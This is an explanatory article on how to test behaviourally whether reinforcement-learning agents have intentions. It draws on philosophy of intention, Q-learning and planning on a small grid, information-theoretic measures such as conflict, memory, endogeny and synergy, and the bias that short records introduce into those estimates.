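# Behavioural tests for intentions in reinforcement-learning agents

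## What an intention is, and the four kinds of agent to be told apart

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and learns by trial and error to behave in ways that bring more reward. Such agents play board games and steer robots, and people readily describe them as wanting to win or meaning to get somewhere. Behavioural tests for intention are meant to show how far an agent's behaviour supports such descriptions when the tester can observe what the agent does but not how it arrives at it.

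Returning to course after a disturbance is not enough to show that an agent intends to reach a goal. For example, an agent on a board with three rows of four cells starts at the left end of the middle row and heads for a reward at the right end. After one step, a disturbance pushes it down into the bottom row. It steps back up, continues right and reaches the reward. An observer would probably say that it meant to get there, but a marble in a gutter also returns to its line after a nudge, and nobody thinks the marble has a purpose. What else would the agent have to do to show that it meant to reach that cell?

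### Desire, intention and intentional action

The answer depends on what "meant to" covers, and philosophers distinguish several things that people often conflate in everyday speech. A desire is a pull towards something, and a person can have conflicting desires without being irrational. *Two Faces of Intention*, by the philosopher Michael Bratman (1984), gives the example of someone who wants to play basketball today and also wants to finish a paper today, but knows there is no time for both. Intending to do both would be irrational, because an intention is a settled commitment to bring something about, which guides later actions and resists reconsideration.

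Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, picks out three features of intention in Bratman's account: it controls conduct when the time comes, it stays in place by default, and it gives further reasoning a starting point. Someone who intends to go to Japan next month stops weighing whether to go and starts checking the calendar and looking for tickets. They keep the plan unless new information reopens the question. Someone who only wants to go has not yet settled whether to go.

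Desires and intentions also differ in what satisfies them. *Intention beyond desire* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a study of how people navigate on grids, repeats an old philosophical example. Tom wants his uncle dead and intends to poison him. On the way to buy the poison, he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Tom has what he desired, but he has not carried out his intention. Similarly, if a push happened to land the agent on the rewarded cell, the agent would get the reward, but a tester would learn nothing about what it had intended.

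An intentional action is an action done in order to bring something about, as opposed to a reflex, a slip or a chance movement. *Intention* (Anscombe, 1963) defines an action as intentional when a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it. The question does not apply if the person replies "I did not know I was doing that", or if the movement was involuntary. The right sense of "Why?" is hard to specify, because a reply such as "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" answers a why-question about something the speaker did, but gives a cause and not a reason for acting.

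The same action can also be described in many ways. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (Bridewell, 2022) illustrates Anscombe's point with a person who reaches for a book and knocks over a coffee. The movement is intentional when described as reaching for the book, but not when described as knocking over the cup. Likewise, the agent's step out of the bottom row is a step north, a return to the middle row and an approach to the reward, so a tester has to say which description the test is about.

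Bratman argues that a person can do something intentionally without having intended to do it. He calls the opposing view, that whoever does something intentionally must have intended to do it, the Simple View, and argues against it with a video game. A player guides one missile with each hand, in two games at once, towards two targets. The player knows that the games are linked so that hitting both targets is impossible, and that if both missiles are about to strike, the machines shut down. Each shot is hard, so trying for both is still sensible. Suppose the player hits target 1 through skill, and so hits it intentionally. The Simple View implies that the player intended to hit target 1 and, since the two attempts were alike, target 2 as well. But nobody can rationally intend two things while knowing that they exclude each other, and this player has done nothing irrational. Bratman concludes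 that the player intended to try to hit target 1, and hit it intentionally, but did not intend to hit it.

The entry on intention in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (*Intention*, 2009) reports Hugh McCann's objection that this multiplies intention-like states. It also describes a way to keep the Simple View by treating consistency among intentions as a demand that good reasons can sometimes outweigh. The dispute matters for testing because, if Bratman is right, an agent can act in order to reach a cell without being committed to reaching it, so evidence of the aim is not yet evidence of the commitment. *The structure of intentional action* (Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, 2026), which proposes a general behavioural measure, partly accepts the Simple View and assumes that an intentional action and the intention behind it are suitably related. A tester can avoid taking sides by running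 separate tests for aiming at an outcome and for sticking to it.

Luck is a further complication. In another of Bridewell's examples, a first-time darts player hits the bullseye with the first dart and throws the next two wide. The player intended the hit, but experiments by the psychologists Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe found that people look for the skill to follow through reliably before they call a result intentional. A single walk back to the middle row could also be luck, so it doesn't show that skill.

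For reasons like these, behavioural testers tend to grade intention rather than give a yes-or-no verdict. Pandžić and colleagues define intention itself as a matter of degree, and point to criminal courts, which have to assess how intentional an act was before they assign responsibility. In *Degrees of Intention*, the philosopher Colin McGinn describes a stubborn intuition to the contrary, that a person either decides to go swimming or does not, and it is hard to say what a weak decision would be. Intentions do vary in firmness, though. Makowski quotes Bratman on plans that a person would reconsider after a slight surprise and plans that only something like an earthquake would disturb. The strength of the evidence varies too, and the method in *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, gives a level of confidence that an agent's behaviour is intentional. A tester can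 grade firmness or evidence without rejecting the intuition McGinn describes. Such a grade is also the most that a tester can honestly report, because the number of observations is finite and agents may act partly by chance.

### The board as a Markov decision process

The usual mathematical description of a task like the one on the board is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, and rewards. The states here are the board's twelve cells. The columns are labelled A to D from the left and the rows 1 to 3 from the bottom, so the agent starts in A2 and the reward is in D2. The actions are steps north, south, east and west, and a step against the edge leaves the agent where it is. One time in ten, a push sends the agent to some other nearby cell instead of the one it chose. Cheng and colleagues announced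 this rate of disturbance to the players in their first experiment. Entering D2 gives a reward of 1 and ends the round, while every other step gives 0.

"Markov" means that the probability of what happens next depends only on the current cell and the chosen action, not on how the agent got there.

Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, which is 0.9. Without pushes, an agent in C2 can collect the full reward of 1 with its next step. From B2 the reward is two steps away and worth 0.9, and from A2 or B1 it is three steps away and worth 0.81. A policy is a rule, possibly probabilistic, that gives an agent's action in each situation. The best policy earns the most discounted reward on average, whichever cell the agent is in.

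Nothing in this description corresponds to an intention. Cheng and colleagues treat the reward function as the counterpart of desire. Under the best policy, each move depends on the rewards, the transition probabilities and the current cell. If the board has a second reward of the same size, a push can turn the agent from one reward to the other, because the policy keeps no record of which one the agent was heading for. In Bratman's terms, the question of where to go is open again at every step. A designer could add such a record to the state, but the standard formulation does not require one.

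### How each agent picks its next step

Now put four agents in B1, just after the push.

A random agent picks actions by chance, whatever it observes. In every cell, including B1, it chooses each direction with probability one in four. The board is small enough that it will still reach D2 eventually, so reaching D2 is very weak evidence that an agent intended to go there.

A reactive agent, or reflex agent, gives a fixed response to its latest observation. For example, a programmer might give the agent this rule: step north in the bottom row, south in the top row and east in the middle row. Starting from B1, the agent steps north and then east, like the agent in the opening scene, although the rule contains nothing about a reward. If the tester moves the reward to A2, this agent will still walk to D2 and stay there, stepping against the edge.

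A model-free agent learns from reward which actions pay, without learning to predict what they lead to. Q-learning is the textbook example. It keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each state s and action a. The number estimates the discounted reward to come if the agent takes action a in state s and chooses the best-rated actions from then on. After every step the agent corrects one entry:

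Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the largest table entry for any action a′ in that state. The term in brackets is the error in the old entry, calculated as what the step now appears to be worth minus the earlier estimate. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of the error that the agent corrects in one update.

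With α set to 0.5, the agent starts with a table of zeros and wanders until it happens to step east from C2 into D2. That raises Q(C2, east) to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. In the next round it steps east from B2 into C2. This brings no reward, but C2 now has an entry of 0.5, so Q(B2, east) becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. In a third round it steps north from B1 into B2, and Q(B1, north) rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.225, or about 0.10. The estimates spread backwards from the reward one cell at a time, and with enough rounds they approach the values worked out above.

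During training, the agent sometimes takes a random action so that it samples steps it would otherwise never try. After training, it looks up the entries for its current cell and takes the action with the largest number. In B1 that will be north or east, depending on how its training went. The agent never works out that north leads to B2. Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, describe this choice as a lookup made without reflection, but argue that such an agent can still have intentions.

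Once learning stops, the Q-learner also gives a fixed response to the cell it is in. It still differs from the reactive agent because it learned its table of responses from reward and will update that table if learning resumes, while the reactive agent follows a programmer's rule that doesn't change.

A model-based agent plans using a model of what its actions lead to, which it has either learned or been given by its designers. In B1 it can compare its options before moving. North leads to B2 and east leads to C1, both two steps from the reward, so each is worth 0.81. Going south is worth 0.73 because the agent hits the edge and loses a step. Going west is worth 0.66 because it leads away from the reward. The agent therefore goes north or east. On larger problems it cannot check every sequence of moves, so designers often use Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead along a sample of promising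 sequences. Ashton and Franklin point out that methods combining model-based and model-free learning have long existed, so the boundary between these two kinds of agent is not sharp either.

The reactive, model-free and model-based agents may all take the same step out of B1. Planning also does not amount to commitment, since a planner that recalculates after every move looks ahead but does not hold to any plan. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, sketched a different design for agents with limited time to think, in which a main purpose of a plan is to limit further deliberation. Such an agent comes closer to having intentions in Bratman's sense, but a model-based agent need not have this design.

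### Entropy and mutual information

Agents that behave the same way on one step can differ in their pattern of behaviour over many steps. Pandžić and colleagues build their five-part measure of intentional action largely from two quantities in information theory that describe such patterns.

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is, in bits. For an outcome X with probabilities p(x) it is

H(X) = − Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

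A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0 bits. The random agent chooses among four equally likely steps, so its entropy is 2 bits.

Mutual information measures how much of that uncertainty disappears when something else, Y, becomes known:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

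The last term is the conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and a friend calls out the result, but gets it wrong one time in ten. The call reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so it carries 0.53 bits about the coin. Random calls would carry 0 bits, while calls that were always wrong would carry the full 1 bit, since the listener could reverse them. Mutual information therefore measures how well one thing predicts another, not how often they agree, and it does not show which of the two, if either, causes the other.

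Suppose the reactive agent, over many rounds with many pushes, steps east three-quarters of the time, north an eighth of the time, and south an eighth of the time. Its steps have an entropy of 1.06 bits. The row completely determines the step, so the mutual information between row and step is also 1.06 bits. The random agent's steps have an entropy of 2 bits, and their mutual information with the row is 0.

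### What the tester has to work with

These figures assume known probabilities, but a tester has only counts taken from the record, which is the sequence of events and actions. An event is one thing the environment presents to the agent at one time step. The tester cannot see whether a rule, a table of learned numbers or a planner produced the actions.

Inspecting an agent's program is often of limited help in identifying its intentions. Ashton and Franklin argue that a learned policy is extremely hard to explain apart from the environment in which the agent learned it. According to *Towards Responsible AI*, agents trained by reinforcement learning have no explicitly modelled beliefs or reasoning, so an observer can infer their intentions only with some probability. Bridewell warns against relying on labels, because some programs have a component called "intention" that stores much less than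 people ordinarily mean by the word. An agent on a grid also cannot answer Anscombe's question "why?", so Pandžić and colleagues ask "how?" instead and examine how actions depend on events and earlier actions.

Agents that work differently inside can behave identically. If the programmer's rule and the trained Q-table give the same step in every cell, a tester cannot tell the two agents apart by watching them on this board with this reward, however long the record. But the tester may be able to reveal a difference by moving the reward while learning continues, blocking a cell, adding a second goal or choosing when to push the agent.

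## Setting up a test: environment, comparison agents and controls

An agent's inner workings affect the record only through its policy, which is why a longer record does not help to separate two agents that share one. On the board, the probability of a particular record is a product in which agent and environment take turns:

P(record) = p(s₁) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × P(s₃ | s₂, a₂) × …

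Here p(s₁) is the probability of the starting cell, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in cell s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that this action leads to cell s′. If two agents have the same π, each possible record has the same probability under both. Any statistic calculated from the records, including mutual information, therefore has the same distribution for both agents. If an agent has a memory, π depends on the whole history rather than only the current cell, but the argument still holds.

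Such coincidences are common, because training moves quite different agents towards the same best policy. A Q-learner whose table has converged and a planner with an accurate model will both walk east along the middle row. In some tasks the match is exact. Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (*On Agentic Behavioral Modeling*, 2026) study a task in which a player repeatedly chooses between two options to find the one that gives a reward more often. They prove that an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule makes the same decisions as one that merely moves an estimate part of the way towards each new outcome, provided the size of the move changes suitably from trial to trial.

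Comparing how fast the agents learn may not tell them apart either. In *The LoCA Regret*, van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) compared Sarsa, a model-free method closely related to Q-learning, with a planner on a grid of 25 by 4 cells. They had handicapped the planner by adding irrelevant information to its states, and the two learned the task from scratch at about the same speed. Their behaviour differed only when the researchers changed a reward in one part of a task that both had already mastered. The planner took the new best route as soon as it had experienced the change, while Sarsa needed more training.

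### Why the tester has to intervene

Sometimes an unfamiliar situation is enough to tell two agents apart. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, trained two agents to collect a reward at one end of a T-shaped maze. Agent A always found the reward on the left when the floor was sand and on the right when it was grass, while agent B trained on all four combinations of floor and reward position. In mazes with agent A's usual pairing, both agents went left with a probability of 0.996 when the reward was on the left. When the researchers placed the reward independently of the floor, this probability stayed at 0.996 for agent B but fell to 0.536 for agent A, because agent A had been using the floor type to choose its direction.

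Moving the reward worked because the two policies differed in situations that the familiar task never produced. If two policies agree in every situation, the tester has to give the agents something new to learn, as van Seijen and colleagues did.

The tester must decide, for each test, whether learning stays on. Pandžić and colleagues' measures assume that the probabilities that generate the record stay constant, which is false of an agent that is still learning. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, froze their agents' weights, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, so that behaviour in new arenas would not reflect further learning. But a test of how fast an agent adjusts to a changed reward needs learning switched on.

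### The environment and the comparison agents

The environment should be small enough for the tester to calculate the best policy. The usual method, value iteration, starts with a value of 0 for every cell and repeatedly applies

V(s) ← maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ r + γ V(s′) ]

where the sum runs over the possible next cells s′. When the values stop changing, the best action in each cell is the one that gives the maximum. With 12 cells and four actions, each pass takes only a few dozen sums. The result shows which steps are mistakes and where two steps are equally good. Without pushes, north and east are equally good in B1, so an agent that sometimes takes one and sometimes the other is not wavering about its goal. Simmons-Edler and colleagues used arenas of 96 by 96 cells with food, water and predators, which produce richer behaviour but are far too large for this calculation.

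The tester then builds at least one agent of each kind (random, reactive, model-free and model-based) and runs the whole test on them first. The tester knows how these agents work, and so can check whether the test gives the right answer for each. Ostwald and colleagues do something similar with models of human choice. They simulate data from each model and check that their analysis identifies the model that produced it. Pandžić and colleagues plan to compare the four kinds of agent in simple tasks, but have so far published only the scores they expect.

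A useful set of comparison agents includes model-free agents both with and without memory. Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained model-free agents with recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next. These agents explored a new arena and then returned to remembered food patches by direct routes, although they had no explicit model of the world. A tester whose only model-free comparison was a Q-table agent might mistake these agents for planners.

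An agent without memory can be just as misleading, because it can act as if it remembers. In another maze, Déletang and colleagues placed a tile at the start to show which end held the reward. An agent with no internal memory chose correctly about 98% of the time, apparently by keeping to the wall on the correct side. When the researchers pushed it to the opposite wall, it almost always went to the wrong end, while an agent with internal memory still chose correctly.

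The comparison agents should also be about equally good at the undisturbed task, or a difference in scores may only reflect skill. A half-trained Q-learner, for example, wanders, which makes its actions hard to predict for reasons unrelated to intention. On the board, the tester could require the reactive, model-free and model-based agents to earn at least 95% of the best policy's average reward from every starting cell, and keep training any learner that falls short. The random agent will never meet this standard, but its scores show what chance alone produces. Agents matched for reward can still behave differently. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues limited an agent's view to what lay ahead of it, they found large differences in behaviour that were not apparent from its final reward.

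### Keeping the test out of the training

A model-free agent can learn a response to anything that happens often enough in training. If training included pushes, the agent's return from B1 to the middle row may be a learned response to being pushed.

An agent with memory can learn to adjust to change. *Learning to reinforcement learn*, a 2016 paper, used a model-free method to train a recurrent agent on a two-stage task. The agent first chose between two options, each of which usually led to a different state, and the state with the better reward varied from round to round. Suppose an unlikely transition takes the agent to a state where it gets a reward. An agent that repeats rewarded choices will make the same first choice again, while a planner will switch, because the other option leads to that state more often. The trained agent chose as a planner would. But the rewards had changed throughout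 its training, so its ability to handle another change is weak evidence that it plans.

For this reason the tester keeps some disturbances out of training. But if too much is withheld, an agent may fail in the bottom row simply because it has never been there. One compromise is to start training rounds in every cell, but save blocked cells and moved rewards for the test. Pushes are then less useful for testing a Q-learner that observes only its current cell. Starting in B1 and landing there after a push look the same to it, so it has already practised the recovery.

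The log should contain every event, every action and the random seeds, which are the numbers that determine a program's random outcomes. Déletang and colleagues' simulator uses the seed to replay a run exactly, and can rewind it to any step and start a new branch. A tester can then run the same round with and without a push, keeping everything before the push identical. Separate seeds for the agent and the environment stop the push from changing the agent's later random draws. Each estimate also needs many runs. Déletang and colleagues used 1,000, which gives a standard error of about 0.016 for a probability near one half.

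### When inability looks like the lack of a goal

An agent may fail a test because it cannot do what the test requires. Déletang and colleagues trained one agent to collect rewards that always lay in the southern quarter of a room. It succeeded 99% of the time there, but only 71% in the west, 51% in the east and 23% in the north. The steady decline with distance from the south suggests that the agent was pursuing the reward but lacked the skill to reach it reliably elsewhere. Someone who saw only the northern trials might conclude that it was not pursuing the reward at all.

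Mirrored and rotated tasks help to check for this. Mirroring the board puts the start in D2 and the reward in A2, still three steps away, and the best policy is the old one with east and west swapped. If an agent can see the reward's location but reaches it only on the original board, the difficulty of the route can't explain its failure on the mirrored one. The agent may have learned to go east, in which case its failure when the tester moves the reward would be weak evidence about whether it has a goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran such checks on a language model in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* and found no significant change in performance.

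If the agent succeeds on every version, a later failure is less likely to be due to inability, provided the disturbed task is no harder than those the agent has mastered. A Q-learner that observes only its own cell cannot see that the reward has moved, so the tester has to retrain it on each version and compare how well it learns.

### How short records inflate the estimates

Even with a well-designed task, a short record makes actions look more predictable than they are. If a random agent chooses among four actions in an environment with 64 possible combinations of events, the true mutual information between events and actions is 0. But a record of 1,000 steps contains only about 16 steps for each combination, and the agent will rarely take each action exactly four times in 16 steps. Counts of 7, 4, 3 and 2 are typical, and their entropy is 1.85 bits instead of 2. The actions therefore seem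 less uncertain once the events are known, so the estimated mutual information is above 0.

Ince, Schultz and Panzeri (2015), in *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities*, give an approximate formula for this bias. When any of A actions can follow any of B combinations of events, the estimate from N steps is too high on average by

(A − 1)(B − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

Here the bias is 3 × 63 / (2 × 1,000 × 0.693), or 0.14 bits. With 8,200 steps it would be about 0.02 bits. The bias also depends on how many different actions follow each combination, so giving every agent a record of the same length does not make the comparison fair. A reactive agent always responds to a combination with the same action, so its estimate has almost no bias.

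The problem is much worse for memory, which is how much an agent's past actions tell about its next one. Four actions allow 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, different ten-step histories. A record of 1,000 steps contains 990 histories with a following action, and a random agent will hardly ever repeat one. Each history then appears to predict the next action perfectly, so the estimate comes out near the maximum of 2 bits, although the true value is 0. The same formula gives the record length that a tester would need for a random agent:

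| Length of history | Possible histories | Steps needed for a bias of 0.01 bits |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 action | 4 | 650 |
| 2 actions | 16 | 3,200 |
| 3 actions | 64 | 14,000 |
| 5 actions | 1,024 | 220,000 |
| 10 actions | 1,048,576 | 227 million |

Shorter histories keep the numbers manageable, but they can miss a plan that spans more steps.

One remedy is to subtract the expected bias. *To BEE or not to BEE* (2025), a comparison of entropy estimators, traces this approach back to Miller. The correction works when the agent has met each combination many times. For the ten-step histories, however, the expected bias is about 2.16 bits, which is more than the estimate itself. Subtracting it would give a negative value, and mutual information cannot be negative.

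*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) reports the same failure in measurements on neural networks. Where the number of occupied categories was more than 30% of the number of samples, the correction changed the average estimate from 2.59 bits to −1.15 bits. Three other corrections barely changed the estimate when almost every category held a single sample. Repeating the measurement did not reveal the bias, because the estimates varied least where the bias was greatest. The number of occupied categories per sample is therefore useful to report. It is 0.064 for the 64 combinations and close to 1 for the ten-step histories.

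As another check, the tester can leave the events in place, shuffle the actions into random order and recalculate the mutual information. Shuffling breaks any real link between events and actions, so whatever information remains is bias. About 100 shuffles are typically enough, according to *Information-theoretic measurements of coupling between structure and dynamics in glass-formers* (2014), and the tester can subtract the average shuffled value from the original estimate. *Information and Protein Interfaces* shows that, in data on contacts between proteins, the shuffled value falls towards 0 as the sample grows, while the corrected estimate stays stable.

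Shuffling can also mislead. A reactive agent's shuffled record has a bias that the original hardly had, so subtracting the shuffled average makes the corrected estimate too low. Shuffling also breaks up runs of repeated actions, and these runs can match long-lasting events by chance. Pairing one round's actions, in their original order, with the events of another round preserves the runs.

Ince and colleagues recommend the uncorrected estimate when the question is only whether actions depend on events, because corrections add variability and make a real link harder to detect. The tester can compare this estimate with those from 99 shuffled records. If there is no link, the original will be the highest of the 100 in only about one test in a hundred. With the ten-step histories, the original and the shuffled records all give nearly 2 bits, so the comparison prevents a false report of memory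 but cannot detect real memory.

Limited data can inflate estimates of synergy, the information that events jointly provide about the next action beyond what they provide individually. Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, simulated two neurons, each with four levels of response, that responded at random to two stimuli. The calculation would be the same for an agent with two actions and two sensors with four readings each. With 100 samples, the bias formula gives 0.11 bits for the pair together and 0.02 bits for each neuron alone, and most of the excess appears as spurious synergy. Averaging over many records of the same length reduces the scatter of the estimates but does not remove this bias.

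## Measuring intention from the record of actions and events

Pandžić and colleagues propose five quantities that, calculated from a long enough record, would together show how intentional an agent's actions are. The formulas use only the events and the actions, not goals or rewards, so a tester could apply the same formulas to a Q-learner, a planner or an animal. Four of the quantities describe the record as a whole. The fifth, local misinformation, measures how much single events made the agent's actual actions less likely, so it is most useful when the tester adds distractions.

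### Where the five dimensions come from

The proposal starts from research on voluntary action in humans, which commonly contrasts actions that people initiate with actions that a stimulus triggers. *Action-Effect Bindings and Ideomotor Learning in Intention- and Stimulus-Based Actions* gives everyday examples. Someone who presses the cappuccino button on a coffee machine does so mainly because they intend to have a hot coffee, while a driver who brakes at a red light is mainly responding to the light.

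Experimenters compare trials in which a cue fixes the response with trials in which participants decide for themselves what to do, when to do it, or whether to do it. In 2008 the neuroscientists Marcel Brass and Patrick Haggard proposed that these three decisions are partly independent in the mind and in the brain.

Zapparoli, Seghezzi and Paulesu (2017), in *The What, the When, and the Whether of Intentional Action*, tested the model on 150 peaks of brain activity from 15 imaging studies. The three decisions involved partly different regions. But when they looked for the same pattern in a much larger database, they found that it came from experiments in which people responded to cues rather than acting on their own intentions. They suggest that intentions work by boosting general-purpose regions that select and inhibit actions. These findings support the idea that intentional action has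 several components more than they support a sharp boundary between intentional and stimulus-driven action.

Pandžić and colleagues use a description of how intentional actions relate to their surroundings, taken from Brass and Haggard and from related work, rather than the division into what, when and whether. The dimension of conflict comes from the competition between several responses when nothing in the surroundings settles what to do. Cognitive control is the ability to keep acting for a goal when something in the surroundings prompts a different action. Memory matters because people who carry out a plan act on an earlier decision, so they have to remember what they meant to do and when. Psychologists call this prospective memory.

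The other two dimensions, endogeny and complexity, concern the link between actions and events. Brass and Haggard wrote that intentional action depends on "complex contextual patterns rather than identifiable single stimuli". For example, whether someone cycles to work may be hard to predict from either the weather or the time of their first meeting alone, but easy from both together. Endogeny is the degree to which no single event predicts the next action. Complexity is measured by synergy, the information about the next action that events provide only in combination.

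### Two lamps and four agents

A very small task is enough to calculate the four record-wide measures exactly. Two lamps are each on or off at random at every step, independently of each other and of everything that happened before. After each step the agent presses left or right. Consider four agents:

- The random agent tosses a fair coin.
- The copying agent presses left when lamp 1 is on and right when it is off.
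- The comparing agent presses left only when the lamps differ.
- The repeating agent ignores the lamps and repeats its last press 90% of the time.

All of them press left half the time in the long run, so their presses have the same entropy, 1 bit, and counting presses would not tell them apart. The copying and comparing agents are both reactive.

**Conflict** is how uncertain the next action remains for someone who knows the current events:

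H(Aₜ₊₁ | Eₜ) = − Σ p(a, e) log₂ p(a | e)

Here Aₜ₊₁ is the next action and Eₜ is all the events at step t, in this case the state of both lamps. The sum runs over every combination of an action a and a lamp state e. The copying and comparing agents have a conflict of 0, because the state of the lamps determines every press. The random and repeating agents have a conflict of 1 bit, because the state of the lamps gives no information about what they will press next.

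The psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed in 1957 that uncertainty could indicate how complex a conflict between responses is. But uncertainty does not show that any responses competed inside the agent. Pandžić and colleagues give the example of an agent that picks among many options by throwing a die. Its actions are highly uncertain, but this is usually not a sign of an intentional choice, unless the agent intended to be surprised. Berlyne also noted that two responses can occur together or interfere with each other only partly. Pandžić and colleagues set this difficulty aside by treating an action as something the agent selects, whether or not it executes other actions at the same time.

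**Memory** is the mutual information between the next action and the actions before it:

M = I(Aₙ; A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁) = H(Aₙ) − H(Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁)

For the repeating agent, the next press has an entropy of 1 bit. Someone who knows the last press can predict the next one correctly nine times in ten, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. Earlier presses give no further information, so the agent's memory is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The other three agents have a memory of 0. The lamps change at random, so even the copying agent's presses show no pattern over time.

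The repeating agent can combine a conflict of 1 bit with substantial memory because conflict is measured without regard to the agent's past. Its next press is completely unpredictable from the lamps but almost fully predictable from its last press. An agent carrying out a plan could produce the same combination if its surroundings did not reveal which plan it had chosen but its earlier actions did. Pandžić and colleagues link memory to Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka's 2014 finding that entropy tends to be lower where intention is stronger. That finding need not contradict the requirement of high conflict, because an action can be uncertain given the current events and still fairly predictable given the past.

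The proposal also contrasts memory for intentions with habit, in which events and actions are closely coupled. Intentional commitment requires high memory even when that coupling is weak. The repeating agent fits this description of commitment because the lamps have no influence on it, but a switch that tends to stick would also fit.

**Endogeny** uses conditional mutual information, which is the information that one thing adds about another for someone who already knows a third. The requirement is that, for every single event Eₜ,ₖ,

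I(Aₜ₊₁; Eₜ,ₖ | Aₜ) ≈ 0

A value near 0 means that endogeny is high. The copying agent fails because lamp 1 adds 1 bit of information about its next press. The comparing agent passes because, when lamp 1 is on, lamp 2 is still equally likely to be on or off, so the agent is equally likely to press left or right. The random and repeating agents also pass, because neither responds to the lamps.

Conditioning on the previous action, Aₜ, matters for agents that respond to an event by changing what they are doing. Suppose an agent switches sides whenever lamp 1 is on and otherwise repeats its last press. Lamp 1 alone does not predict whether the agent will press left or right, but lamp 1 and the last press together predict it perfectly, so the formula gives 1 bit. Ordinary mutual information would be 0, and the agent would pass even though lamp 1 triggers every switch.

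### Calculating synergy

The comparing agent is an exclusive-or (XOR) gate, the standard example of synergy. The two lamps together determine whether it presses, so they give 1 bit of information about the press. Each lamp alone gives 0 bits, so the whole bit is synergy.

Other cases are harder because single events carry some information, and what they carry may overlap. Subtracting the information in each event from the information in the events together would then remove the shared information twice. For example, if the lamps always matched and an agent copied them, the lamps together would carry 1 bit and each alone would carry the same bit, so the subtraction would give 1 − 2 = −1.

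Griffith and Koch (2012), in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, therefore subtract what they call the union information, which counts overlapping information once:

S = I(E₁, …, Eₙ; A) − I∪(E₁, …, Eₙ; A)

I∪ = min I*(E₁, …, Eₙ; A), where P*(Eₖ, A) = P(Eₖ, A) for every k

The asterisks refer to an imaginary version of the environment in which each event on its own has the same relation to the action as in the real one, but the relations among the events may differ. The union information is the minimum, over all such versions, of the information that the events together provide about the action. Synergy is any information the real events together provide beyond that minimum.

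In one allowed version, the comparing agent presses at random. Each lamp alone is still uninformative about the press, and the lamps together are now uninformative too, so the union information is 0 and the synergy is 1 bit. For the copying agent, every allowed version must preserve the perfect link between lamp 1 and the press, so the union information is 1 bit and the synergy is 0.

An agent that presses left only when both lamps are on gives a less extreme result. It presses left a quarter of the time, so its presses have an entropy of 0.81 bits. The two lamps together account for all of this entropy, and either lamp alone accounts for 0.31 bits. When lamp 1 is off, the agent always presses right, but when it is on, which is half the time, left and right are equally likely. Knowing the state of lamp 1 therefore leaves an average of 0.5 bits of uncertainty, and the same is true of lamp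 2.

In one allowed version of the task, the lamps always match. In a quarter of cases both are on and the agent presses left, in another quarter both are on and it presses right, and in the remaining half both are off and it presses right. Each lamp has the same relation to the press as in the real task, but the second lamp adds no information to the first. Together they carry 0.31 bits about the press, the minimum for any allowed version, because each lamp alone carries that much. The synergy is therefore 0.81 − 0.31 = 0.50 bits.

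Simple subtraction would give only 0.19 bits. In 2012, Griffith and Koch had no exact formula for the minimum and could only place the synergy in this case between 0.27 and 0.50 bits. For larger problems, they recommend a numerical search. *A Measure of Synergy based on Union Information* (2024) lists three measures proposed after theirs and adds its own, so a tester has to report which one they used. Pandžić and colleagues choose Griffith and Koch's measure because it works with any number of events.

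The table below gives the results for the four agents in bits. The endogeny column shows the larger of the two lamps' values, so 0 is a pass.

| Agent | Conflict | Memory | Endogeny formula | Synergy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copying | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Comparing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Repeating | 1 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |

The definition requires relatively high conflict, informative past actions, no single event that reliably predicts the next action, and events that together predict it. Each of the four agents fails at least one requirement, which is the right result because none of them has a goal.

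### The predicted scores

Pandžić and colleagues list the lack of empirical validation among the limitations of their framework. These are the scores they expect in simple tasks:

| Dimension | Random | Reactive | Model-free | Model-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | high | low | medium | medium |
| Cognitive control | none | none | some | strong |
| Memory | low | low | medium | high |
| Endogeny | low | low | medium | high |
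| Complexity | low | low | medium | high |

The web page for the project behind the proposal, Utrecht University's *Empowering Human Intentions*, lists the paper among the contributions to the 2026 Artificial Life Conference. As of June 2026, the page listed no study that reported measurements.

The predictions are also hard to refute as they stand, because they include no thresholds in bits for "medium" or "high", and the proposal has no rule for combining the five scores into one degree of intention. A tester would have to set the thresholds and the rule before looking at the results.

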